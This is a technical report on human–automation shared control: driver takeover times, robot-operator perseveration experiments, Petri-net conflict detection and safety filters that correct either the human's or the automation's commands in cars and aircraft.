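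A takeover continues after the driver touches the controls. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared takeover requests made five and seven seconds before an obstacle, and found that drivers with less time decided sooner but drove worse. In another simulator study, by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of the steering. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews work that links supervision with boredom, excessive trust and slower reactions as the level of automation rises.

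In 2024 NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, an assistance system that the driver must supervise. It identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit something although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 crashes that it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, so even that much warning doesn't ensure that a supervising driver will avoid a crash. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver's own input had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering, which is the kind of accidental takeover that Regulation 157 is meant to prevent. These figures don't measure how often supervision works, because they exclude the crashes that drivers prevented.

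In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It cited 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and turning into the wrong lane, and 14 of those reports involved crashes. One question was whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. Opening an investigation doesn't answer that question, but it matters because a car that suddenly turns across a lane gives its supervisor much less time than one that drifts slowly towards the kerb.

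A driver can make up some of the missing safety margin if they have several seconds and a clear sign that the controller will not act. The margin is most needed when the controller fails silently with two seconds left, but the claim is much weaker in that case.

### Blending the two steering commands

Blending tries to avoid the takeover altogether by keeping both parties at the controls. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous sharing through the steering wheel worked better than switching between manual and supervised driving, and reduced drivers' workload. In its simplest form, the car's steering command is

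*u* = *λu*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*u*ₐ,

where *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ₐ is the automation's, and *λ* is the human's share, between 0 and 1. A steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, can mix the commands electronically. The driver may then feel nothing of the automation's contribution.

The alternative is for both to act on the same steering wheel, which is called haptic shared control. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver's arms and the automation's motor as springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own preferred angle. If the arms have stiffness *K*ₕ and the motor *K*ₐ, and we ignore the forces from the road, the wheel settles where

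*λ* = *K*ₕ/(*K*ₕ + *K*ₐ).

If the driver and the automation hold the steering wheel with equal stiffness, and the driver aims for 10 degrees while the automation's target is zero, the wheel settles at 5 degrees. If the driver holds it three times as stiffly as the automation, it settles at 7.5 degrees. The driver can therefore gain more control by tensing their arms, and can feel the disagreement through their hands.

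Izadi and Ghasemi let the automation adjust its own stiffness. In their simulations, it softens when the aim is to give the driver more control and stiffens when the driver is steering too weakly to avoid an obstacle. This makes the transfer of authority smoother. The designer still has to choose between these aims, and that choice depends on whether the driver or the automation is right.

Most blending schemes assume that the automation is more reliable than the driver, as *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* points out. If it isn't, the driver has to cancel its errors as well as steer. Suppose the road is straight and faulty automation steers 4 degrees to the left. With equal shares, the driver must steer 4 degrees to the right just to stay in the lane. If the driver has only a quarter of the authority, this becomes

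(0.75 × 4)/0.25 = 12 degrees.

A controller with most of the authority can do a great deal of damage before the driver works out how much correction it needs.

The paper proposes reducing the automation's authority as its commands become more dangerous. A risk module predicts where those commands would take the car half a second later and compares that position with a safe area between the road edges and other vehicles. As the predicted position gets closer to the edge of this area, the risk score rises and the driver gets more control of the steering. The paper reports that this compensated for degraded automation in its tests.

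At 30 m/s, the car travels 15 m in half a second, and few drivers could take over in that time unless they were already steering. A longer prediction would give them more time, but the paper notes that it would also be less accurate. A more basic problem is that the module calculates the safe area from the car's own sensor data. It can detect when a steering motor turns too far, because the predicted path then leaves the safe area. But if the sensors have missed a pedestrian, the safe area includes where she is standing, so the calculated risk is low and the automation keeps its authority.

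### Cars with nobody to take over

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. According to AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules do not cover assistance systems, so those remain under Regulation 171. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this mainly through a documented safety case and monitoring on the road. According to an official summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests, so they will probably contain fewer fixed distances and times than Regulation 157 does.

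The rules are not yet binding on manufacturers everywhere. A UN official told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, but WAM gave a date about a month after adoption. January seems more likely for the version under the 1958 agreement, in which countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 157 took seven months to take effect by the same route, according to United Nations treaty records. The United States and China voted for a parallel version under a different agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country under that agreement must go through its own process and may decide not to adopt the rules.

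The forum also amended about 90 other regulations, partly to accommodate vehicles without conventional driver controls. Robotaxi companies have already begun to move people away from those controls. When Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat, where they could not reach the pedals. A monitor sitting there might be able to order a stop, but can't brake a little earlier or steer a little wider. In a car with no controls, a passenger who thinks the car is following a lorry too closely can only accept the distance or ask to get out.

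## An experiment on operators in conflict with a ground robot

People controlling a machine can fail to give up control even when it displays the reason they should, just as the supervisor of an automated car may fail to take control in time. Researchers at the aerospace school ISAE and the research centre ONERA, in Toulouse, created this kind of conflict with a small ground robot. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports the main results.

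### A low battery at the wrong moment

Thirteen members of ISAE's defence staff took part, all with experience of operating robots. Each sat indoors at a screen, out of sight of the robot. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a black metal target with "OK" written on one side and "KO" on the other. The operator then received a message to take the joystick and read both sides. The camera had to be within 1.5 metres of the target, so the operator had to watch the video closely.

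At this point an experimenter triggered a simulated low-battery event. The safety margin here is the charge that would be left after the drive home. To protect it, the robot's software began to drive back to base by the shortest route, and three things changed on the screen:

- The battery icon turned orange, with "Low battery" below it.
- The mode display flashed "Supervised" twice, which meant that the robot was driving itself.
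- The mission display changed from "Search target" to "Back to base".

The operator could still take over by moving the joystick, but the robot rolled away again whenever they let go. Tessier and Dehais warn about this back-and-forth.

The researchers had told the operators to let the robot return at once if its battery ran low, had them practise this once, and checked that they understood.

### Who persisted and what they looked at

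Nine of the 13 kept trying to read the target. They said afterwards that the robot had surprised them, and that they had noticed neither the low battery nor the other changes on the screen, although they had 50 seconds to do so. The other four soon noticed the failure and let the robot go. An eye tracker and electrodes on the chest recorded how the two groups differed during the conflict:

| | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
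|---|---|---|
| Average rise in heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |
| Viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All four |

Some of this contrast is unsurprising, because the nine were still driving and the four had stopped. The four had also looked at more of the screen before the conflict began, which may mean that some people are less prone to this mistake. But four people are too few to settle that, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on this group. The main result is also imprecise, because with nine out of 13 persisting, the true share among such operators could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. The mission also lasted only about four minutes and included only one event that could cause a conflict.

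*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gives a slightly different count of 14 operators, of whom 10 persisted. It also lists the alerts that each operator looked at. Seven of the 10 who persisted had looked at one or more, so most of them had not missed the alerts entirely. Six of those seven had looked at the new mode or the new mission stage but not at the battery, so they had a clue to what the robot was doing but not to why. The seventh had looked only at the battery. All four operators who understood the conflict had looked at the battery and at least one other alert, and they took between 6 and 35 seconds to resolve it.

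### Perseveration and attentional tunnelling

Perseveration means continuing to pursue a goal after it has stopped making sense. Patients with some kinds of brain damage do this, and *Momentary lapse of control*, a review in a neuroscience journal, suggests that stress can temporarily impair a healthy brain in a similar way. Attentional tunnelling means concentrating so completely on one display or task that other important information goes unnoticed. The two tend to reinforce each other, because an operator who misses the reason to stop will keep trying, and the effort leaves less attention for anything else.

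Tunnelling and perseveration can also occur separately, since a pilot may know that a landing is dangerous and attempt it anyway. Researchers do not always distinguish them. Tessier and Dehais cite a finding by France's air accident investigators that tunnelling was responsible for more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes. Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, in *GHOST*, give what seems to be the same figure for perseveration.

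Another alarm may not help someone in this state. To respond, people have to detach their attention from what they are doing, move it and fix it on something new. An alarm gives them something new to look at but may not break their original focus, and extra alarms can make things worse, as they did for the 737 MAX crews. The robot experiment is only modest evidence for this. Its alerts were silent (an orange icon, two flashes and a change of label), so it does not show that operators would have missed a loud alarm.

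### One steering resource and two users

Mercier and colleagues wanted the robot's software to recognise and resolve such a conflict. Their program treats everything a plan needs as a resource, whether physical, such as steering, or abstract, such as a safe distance from obstacles. It links these resources in a dependence graph, where each arrow shows that one resource depends on another. For example, the robot's navigation to a given point depends on energy, a known position, the steering and a safe distance.

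Suppose the operator now moves the joystick. The program adds a second task to the graph, navigation by the operator, which also needs the steering. Two users cannot share the steering, so the program registers a conflict and looks for a way out:

1. It keeps the existing authority and searches for a plan that meets both goals. If the operator has the right to take the steering, the robot might wait until they have finished and then continue.
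2. If it finds no such plan, it can change who may take the steering from whom. If the operator drives too close to an obstacle, the robot can temporarily gain the right to steer away.
3. If that fails as well, it gives up one or more goals.

The program also registers a conflict when a resource disappears while a task is using it, as the robot's energy did when the battery ran low. The new plan was to return to base, but that required the steering, which the operator was using.

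The graph shows where the two plans conflict, but not when the program should take authority away from the operator. Mercier and colleagues leave the criteria for that decision to future experiments.

### How a conflict shows up as a deadlock

Some conflicts arise because one party changes the state of the machine without the other knowing. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais use Petri nets to look for these conflicts. A Petri net is a diagram of "places", which hold tokens, and "transitions", which move the tokens when an event occurs. A transition can occur only if every place that feeds it holds a token.

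For the robot's steering, a small net needs four places:

- R1: the operator is steering.
- R2: the robot is steering.
- H1: the operator believes that they are steering.
- H2: the operator believes that the robot is steering.

At first R1 and H1 each hold a token, because the operator is steering and knows it. Control can then pass to the robot in two ways:

| Transition | Places that must hold a token | Places that hold a token afterwards |
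|---|---|---|
| Agreed handover | R1 and H1 | R2 and H2 |
| Hidden handover | R1 | R2 and H1 |

After a hidden handover, the robot is steering but the operator believes they still are. The agreed handover can no longer occur because it needs a token in place R1, which is now empty. A computer can find this deadlock by searching for blocked transitions, without a list of the mistaken beliefs an operator might hold.

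A designer can either remove the hidden handover, so that control changes only by agreement, or have the machine announce it. An announcement should move the operator's token from H1 to H2, but Pizziol and colleagues treat this as uncertain because a person may miss or misread the message. In the robot experiment, most operators did not take in three such announcements.

The robot's actual behavior was more complicated than this net shows. Moving the joystick returned the token to R1, and releasing the joystick triggered the hidden handover again, so the net would loop. A search for deadlocks alone could miss this kind of conflict.

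Experts can also misunderstand what automation is doing. In July 2011, ONERA's uncrewed helicopter Ressac was flying to its first waypoint when it began to rain, and a safety pilot took over to land it. The pilot happened to fly over the waypoint, and the software, which could not detect the takeover, recorded that stage as complete. When the rain stopped and the pilot switched the automation back on, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The test team expected it to go to the first, so they thought it had failed and began to panic. Nobody worked out what had happened, although about a dozen other team members were involved in the flight.

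### Blanking the operator's screen

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested a way to break the operator's focus. They ran the robot mission with 23 people, randomly divided into two groups. Twelve saw only the usual alerts. For the other 11, the robot stopped when the battery signal came, and the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then appeared in place of the video for three seconds, and stayed on top of the restored video for three more.

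Eight of the 12 operators who saw only the usual alerts persisted, compared with one of the 11 who also received the explanation. If the explanation had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 100 such experiments. Nine of the 11 looked away from the blank area within a second, and five of those nine looked straight at the battery gauge. During the conflict, the average heart rate of the 11 operators was 1.6 beats per minute above resting level, compared with 11.5 for those who saw only the usual alerts.

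The untreated group probably consisted mostly of the 13 operators from the main experiment, so its result is probably not an independent confirmation of the earlier one. The group's averages for age, viewing time and screen areas all fit those 13 operators with one person left out.

All 11 treated operators understood that the battery was low, including the one who carried on. Mercier and colleagues, who count 12 treated operators, report that 10 gave up control at once, one did so after 26 seconds and one never did. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais explain in a second paper, *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (2010), that the last two wanted to stay near the target and thought they had enough time. They now had the information they had been missing, but they judged the risk differently. An estimate of how long the battery would last might have helped them more than another warning.

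It is unclear which part of the treatment worked, because the operators got the blank screen, the explanation and the stationary robot together. A message across the video might have been enough. The treatment began at the moment of the failure, before the operators had missed any alerts, so the experiment shows that the method can prevent perseveration but is weaker evidence that it can stop perseveration that has gone on for some time. The experiment didn't test changes to the robot's plan, such as letting the operator finish reading the target before the robot left.

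Taking information away from an operator is risky, and Dehais and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort. An aircraft, unlike a ground robot, cannot stop while its operator reads a message. The system would also need a reliable way to tell when to act. Tessier and Dehais tried to detect tunnelling by computing a score from eye movements and heart rate. In the two cases they show, the score became high while the operator was driving by hand, before the conflict started. One of those operators later understood the conflict, so a system that relied on this score alone would have blanked the screen of someone who was coping well.

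### Tests with pilots

The idea of removing a display came from earlier work with pilots. In the GHOST experiments of December 2002, pilots in a flight simulator tried to land at Francazal, near Toulouse, in poor visibility. The safe choice was to fly back to Toulouse-Blagnac airport, but none of the seven pilots without help did. Four crashed, and three landed when the runway happened to appear through the fog.

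For 12 other pilots, an experimenter briefly replaced the navigation instrument they were watching with short messages. Nine turned back. One, who had circled five times, crashed and said he had not noticed any of the messages. But all 12 had already circled Francazal at least twice when the messages appeared, whereas five of the seven pilots without help had crashed or landed after one circuit. The 12 may therefore have been more cautious from the start.

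The wording of the message also mattered. Pilots ignored "Don't land", which they took for a simulator fault, but responded at once to "Fly back to Blagnac". This is consistent with Dehais and colleagues' expectation that an explanation would work better than an alarm alone.

A later simulator study tested the Petri nets themselves. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot, searched its model for blocked transitions and found three. They then put 10 general aviation pilots, with between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying experience, through a flight that included all three:

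| What the autopilot did | Pilots affected | Noticed | Handled it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excess speed when the pilot had ordered level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, just before levelling off | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when the pilot had ordered a descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

In the first case, air traffic control had ordered level flight to avoid another aircraft, so the climb could have caused a collision. (The paper's summary says that eight pilots missed this conflict, but its detailed results show seven.)

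These failures are striking because the pilots knew that the autopilot would surprise them. The researchers had told them the purpose of the experiment, taught them the rules and made them practise all three situations. The model correctly predicted that the three changes could cause trouble, but it could not predict how much. All the pilots noticed the disconnection because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their assigned height, but half took more than 18 seconds to stabilise the aircraft, which only required pressing a button.

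The study did not measure how pilots handled mode changes that the model classified as safe, so it cannot show how well the model separates dangerous changes from harmless ones. Airline pilots, who have more experience with automation, might do better than those tested. In the third conflict, only one pilot said he understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed. Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying the reason for the mode change, in this case that the speed was too high and the target altitude was inconsistent with a climb.

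## Safety filters that correct the human and that correct the machine

In the Toulouse experiments, a conflict could end only after somebody noticed it. A safety filter doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because it is a program that checks each command before it takes effect and changes any that would lead towards failure. Airbus's normal law works this way, using separate limits on load, bank and angle of attack that engineers set by hand. Some newer filters calculate what the machine can still do and derive a single limit from that. Most of them correct the human, but a design from 2026 corrects the automation.

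### The margin now and the margin still achievable

Researchers at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute built a filter for racing drivers. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, base it on three quantities:

- *g* is the present safety margin. In their simulator it is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. Once *g* is negative, the car has left the track or hit something.
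- *V* is the worst margin still achievable from the present state, meaning the smallest value that *g* will reach if the car does the safest possible thing from now on.
- *Q* is the same worst margin if the car first carries out a given command and does the safest thing afterwards.

If a command *u* takes the car from state *x* to state *x*′, then

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = min{*g*(*x*), *V*(*x*′)},

and *V*(*x*) is the highest *Q* that any command offers.

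For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s is 50 m from a stationary vehicle. The car can brake at 8 m/s² but cannot steer around the vehicle. The present margin *g* is 50 m. Stopping takes 39.1 m, so *V* is 10.9 m. If the driver holds the speed for another tenth of a second before braking, *Q* is 8.4 m. If the driver holds it for half a second, *Q* is −1.6 m. At the end of that half-second, the car is still 37.5 m from the vehicle, but a crash is certain.

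Because *V* is based on the best available command, it also accounts for steering. If the next lane is empty and the filter is allowed to steer into it, the last moment to act moves from about 1.6 seconds before impact to about 0.7. Such a filter has less need than an emergency brake to interfere with a driver who is about to swerve, provided it has correctly detected that the lane is empty.

### Waiting for zero or nudging beforehand

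The simplest filter built on these quantities is a last-resort filter. It does not intervene while *V* is above zero. When *V* reaches zero, it completely replaces the driver's command with the fallback, the command with the highest *Q*. This gives the driver as much freedom as possible up to the limit, but the override is abrupt and ignores what the driver was trying to do.

The rule also has a small flaw when a computer runs it in steps. The filter in the simulator acted 30 times a second, and at 25 m/s a car covers 0.83 m in one step. If *V* is 0.5 m, the rule still lets the driver hold the speed, and one step later *V* is −0.33 m. Testing *Q* before the command takes effect avoids this.

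The Princeton and Toyota filter does test *Q*. At each step it picks the command nearest to the driver's that satisfies

*Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *γV*(*x*),

where *γ* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose that *V* is 10, *γ* is 0.8 and the driver's command has a *Q* of 5. The command must reach 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the filter alters it just enough to get there. A last-resort filter would do nothing yet.

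The computer finds the new command by trying 2,000 candidates on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback. The fallback's *Q* always equals *V*, here 10. If *Q* rises evenly along the line from 5 to 10, the acceptable command nearest the driver's lies 60% of the way to the fallback. At the next step *V* may fall from 8 to 6.4, then to 5.1, and so on, so it can approach zero but not cross it.

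A higher *γ* makes the filter act earlier and more gently. Oh and colleagues chose 0.7 after trying the filter themselves, then tested ten values from 0 to 0.9 with an automated driver. Higher values gave a smoother ride but changed the driver's commands more. The value 0.7 had the best combined score, but that score included two measures of smoothness and only one of control, so a designer who cared more about control would probably choose a lower value.

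"Earlier" is relative. In the braking example, with *γ* at 0.7, the filter first acts when one step at full speed would use up more than 30% of *V*. That happens when *V* falls below

0.83/0.3 ≈ 2.8 m,

or about 0.11 seconds before a last-resort filter would take over. A driver may feel the difference between a push that builds up over a tenth of a second and one that arrives at full strength, but it is much too short to serve as a warning.

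### Barrier functions

The condition on *Q* is a version of an older idea, the control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory and describe uses that range from car safety systems to robots walking on stepping stones. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive or zero in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands for which

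d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. If *h* is a car's distance from the edge of its lane and *α* is 1 per second, the car may drift towards the edge at 1 m/s when it is 1 m away, but at only 0.2 m/s when it is 20 cm away. A machine that starts in the safe region and always obeys the condition can never leave it.

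It is hard to find an *h* that produces a rule the machine can obey. Suppose the engineer uses the distance to the stationary vehicle, again with *α* at 1 per second. At 25 m/s the rule lets the driver continue until the car is 25 m away, then requires braking at 25 m/s², three times what the tyres can deliver. To keep the required braking to 8 m/s², *α* must be no more than 0.32 per second, and the filter then has to start braking 78 m from the obstacle. That is twice the distance the car needs to stop, and an alert driver would find such early braking irritating.

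*V* avoids both mistakes because it already accounts for what the brakes can do. Oh and colleagues prove that *V* is a valid barrier function, with the condition on *Q* as its step-by-step form. Their version also does not need the equations for how the car moves, which the simulator does not provide.

### The racing study

Oh and colleagues recruited 83 people to drive a powerful car around a simulated Silverstone circuit against one slower opponent. They divided the participants into three groups with similar driving experience. Twenty-nine people drove with the new filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Everybody drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and five more minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would not explain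 a difference between the groups. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

The new filter kept failures close to zero, and its drivers had significantly fewer failures overall than those without a filter. The other comparisons for the middle session were mixed:

| | New filter compared with none | New filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | Less often, but not significantly |
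| Collisions | Fewer, but not significantly | Fewer, but not significantly |
| Drivers' confidence in their safety | Significantly higher | Higher, but not significantly |
| Sense of control | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
| Reported smoothness | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

So the new filter's advantage over the last-resort filter is in how the driving felt, and the study does not establish that the new filter is safer. Oh and colleagues also conclude that it does not reduce the driver's sense of control compared with having no filter, but this rests on the lack of a significant difference, which is weak support. With groups of 29 and 25, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, and could easily miss a moderate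 loss of control.

A plausible explanation for the result on collisions is that the researchers treated opponents as part of the surroundings during training. If they had assumed that opponents would act in the most dangerous way possible, the filter would have had to keep the car away from anyone who could swerve into it, and nobody could have overtaken. They accepted some risk of collision so that racing remained possible.

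The new filter intervened in 30.3% of the driving time and the last-resort filter in 19.7%, but its average change to the driver's commands was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305. (The measure combines steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1.) This fits the description of the filter as "nudging early and lightly" in Princeton University's *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*. How much control the drivers kept in total depends on what the averages cover. If they cover the whole session, as the paper's charts of the same measure do, the new filter changed the commands 40% less overall. If they cover only the interventions, the totals are nearly equal:

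0.303 × 0.184 ≈ 0.056 and 0.197 × 0.305 ≈ 0.060.

In that case the filter overrode the driver almost as much in total, but with smaller corrections. Drivers preferred it either way, which suggests that the size of the largest corrections matters more to people than how often the filter intervenes. People looking for nuisance activations usually count interventions, which would rank the preferred filter as worse because it intervened more often.

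The drivers sat in a rig that did not move, so they could see a jerk but not feel it. The questionnaire had one positive and one negative statement for each quality, and drivers' answers to the two statements on predictability were barely consistent (a reliability of 0.175, where 0.7 is a common minimum). The last-resort filter's poor rating for predictability is therefore unreliable. The scales for control, smoothness and satisfaction all scored above 0.7.

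### Signs of over-reliance

The third session tested whether drivers had come to depend on the filter. In the appendix, Oh and colleagues compare each driver's final lap time in every session. The unassisted group kept getting faster. Both assisted groups were fastest in the second session, when drivers with the new filter averaged less than three minutes a lap. Both groups slowed down once the assistance was removed, and ended up slightly slower than the unassisted group.

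None of these differences was statistically significant. The pattern is consistent with drivers learning less because the filter corrected them, but ten minutes of assistance is a short time to form a habit. Lap times are also an indirect measure of dependence, because they combine a driver's ordinary speed with the time lost to mistakes, such as restarting from a standstill after leaving the track.

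The researchers suggest adding a coaching layer that cues drivers before the filter needs to act, without touching the controls. This might help drivers learn, but it would also bring back warnings, which people ignore when there are too many.

### Why a learned value function proves nothing by itself

In theory, the filter guarantees safety, but only if *V* and *Q* are exactly right. The fallback always has a *Q* equal to *V*, so at least one command always satisfies the condition. Any command that satisfies it leaves *V* at or above zero, and the same argument then applies at the next step.

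Exact methods can handle about six variables, because computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The racing filter used 133, including speeds, tyre angles and distances to the edge of the track. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate *Q* over 12.8 million steps, which took more than three weeks. The network can overestimate *Q*. Suppose the true *Q* of a command is −1, but the network estimates it at 3 when *V* is 4. With *γ* at 0.7, the filter requires only 2.8, so it will approve the command and the car will crash.

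A similar problem arose when the computer searched all possible commands for the one nearest to the driver's. Safety was unsatisfactory, probably because a wide search tends to find commands that the network has overrated. Searching only along the line towards the fallback worked much better, since it also used what a second network had learned about driving safely. Narrowing the search was sensible, but the mathematics did not require it, and the need for it shows that the estimate of *Q* was not good enough alone.

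The remaining evidence comes from 29 drivers, who spent a total of 290 minutes with the new filter switched on. Even if it never failed in that time, this would show only that failures happen less than about once every 97 minutes, on one track in ideal weather. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, and point to statistical and mathematical methods that could check it.

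A second learned filter was designed with a hard constraint that did not always hold in practice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, estimated *V* and *Q* from more than 300 avoidance runs by four drivers. They trained a steering controller never to enter a state from which a collision was unavoidable. In simulations with a driver who reacted poorly, it succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for the two rival methods. Some of the failures may be due to the driver, who kept a share of the steering and all of the braking.

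### Tests on real vehicles

Zhao and colleagues also tested their system on a full-size electric car at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), and report that it intervened close to the point of no return and prevented collisions. In 2025, two other teams tested filters that use hand-made barrier functions, which are easier to check.

Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, put a safety filter on a test vehicle with electronic steering. The lane was virtual, 3.5 m wide and invisible to the driver, who deliberately tried to steer out of it at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The filter kept the whole car inside the lane at all three speeds, and the sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s², no more than in a brisk bend.

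The filter's safe region was an ellipse of allowed combinations of position and heading, smaller than the true safe region. When the car pointed straight ahead, the ellipse let it move 60 cm from the centre of the lane, although its side would not touch the line until 85 cm. The car sometimes strayed slightly outside the ellipse because the filter's equations ignored tyre slip and the give in the steering, but the extra margin absorbed these errors. This is a good argument for making a barrier deliberately somewhat cautious, even though the filter then acts sooner than it strictly must.

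The lane filter was also far more cautious in its timing than the racing filter. Its *α* was 1 per second. A *γ* of 0.7 applied 30 times a second corresponds to

*α* = −30 × ln 0.7 ≈ 10.7 per second,

so the racing filter allows a margin to shrink about 11 times as fast. That seems right for people who have chosen to drive at the limit, and wrong for a commuter.

Vörös and colleagues leave the task of inferring the driver's intentions to another system in the car, so their filter would restrain a driver swerving around a fallen branch as firmly as one who had dozed off. They also expect the filter to need a better tyre model before it can work at higher speeds.

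Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, studied drifting, a much more skilled kind of driving in which the rear tyres slide while the driver keeps the car under control. Ordinary stability control prevents drifting because it confines the car to states in which it would stay stable without further correction. They calculated a larger region of states from which the car can still recover, and filtered the driver's commands only to keep the car within it. The car drifted around a closed course without leaving this region. The better calculation of the safety margin removed most of the conflict between driver and controller, because the old limit had ruled out states from which the car could recover.

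### Filtering the automation

All of these filters treat the human's command as the suspect one. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, which cites MCAS as a motivation, filters the automation's commands and leaves the pilot's alone. The aircraft receives the sum of the two. At every moment the filter passes on the assistance nearest to what the automation asked for, subject to three limits that come from a model of the pilot flying alone:

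1. The pilot's workload must not rise too far above what the modelled pilot would experience.
2. It must not fall too far below that either, because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.
3. The state of the aircraft and pilot must stay close to the modelled state.

Workload here means the square of the pilot's control command plus the square of the command's rate of change. It is high when the pilot holds a large input or moves the controls quickly.

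Using a model addresses a weakness in a method that Uzun and Yildiz published in 2025, which calculated the workload limits from the actual flight. If a rule said that assistance may not move the nose more than 1 degree from where it was a second ago, a fault that pushed the nose down by half a degree per second would never break the rule, and after 20 seconds the nose would be 10 degrees too low. Measuring the 1 degree from where the pilot alone would have put the nose would stop the same fault after two seconds.

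Withdrawing the assistance altogether is always within the limits. The paper assumes that the pilot and aircraft are stable together, so that once the automation stops, any disturbance it caused dies away. From this, it proves that the filter can always find a permitted command and that the limits will hold. The learned version of the racing filter has no such proof, although the proof here is for a simplified model of the aircraft and pilot.

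### Four faults in a simulated F-16

The simulations used an F-16 whose pilot tried to follow a slowly changing target for the nose's pitch. Assistance began after ten seconds, either working properly or with one of four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone, so a negative figure is an improvement:

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter | Time during which the filter changed the assistance |
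|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily further in one direction | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one large value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed, so that it opposes the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

The filter limited the harm from every fault. Amplified assistance made the aircraft unstable, but with the filter the pilot did better than without assistance, probably because the assistance still pushed in the right direction and only its strength was wrong. The filter reduced the largest departure from normal workload under amplified assistance from 2.43 to 0.023. Reversed assistance still did some harm, because the filter's limits allow the automation a little influence, whether good or bad.

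The first row shows that when nothing was wrong, the filter still interfered more than half of the time and removed more than half of the benefit. These were nuisance activations, but they affected the automation instead of the human. The third limit, on deviation from the modelled flight, caused most of the interference because the designers had made it tight. Loosening it would let good assistance help more but also let faulty assistance harm more, because the filter cannot distinguish between them.

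The paper also compares the new method with the 2025 method under the drifting fault. The 2025 method's limits moved with the disturbed aircraft and kept letting the growing fault through, while the new filter pushed the assistance towards zero. The comparison covers only this fault, which is the kind the new method was designed to counter.

These simulations replaced the human pilot with a formula that had three constants and did not account for inattention or startle. The simulated pilot was not especially accurate. The target pitch had a typical size of 5.7 degrees, and the pilot alone typically missed it by 3.5 degrees. A filter that holds the aircraft close to such a flight preserves the pilot's usual performance, whether or not that is safe. It does not keep the aircraft away from the ground or a stall, so the aircraft could descend into a hillside with the workload well within limits.

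The filter also needs the target that the pilot is trying to follow. Researchers supply it in a simulation, but in a cockpit often only the pilot knows it. A filter that inferred the wrong target would set its limits around that target instead of the pilot's.

### Which fallback to trust

Each filter needs a command it can always fall back on. The racing filter uses the machine's safest action, and the F-16 filter uses the pilot's unassisted command.

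The machine's action is safe only if its model and sensor data are accurate. Suppose a filter learned *V* on a dry road, but the road is now wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². At 25 m/s and 50 m from an obstacle, the filter still calculates a *V* of 10.9 m and does not intervene. The car now needs 78 m to stop, so the true value is −28 m. Bad sensors are worse, because they can make the filter change a correct command into a harmful one. Near Bilbao, a filter with the same frozen angle-of-attack readings would have classified the nose-down command as safe and the pilot's pull as dangerous. Choosing the command nearest to the pilot's would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

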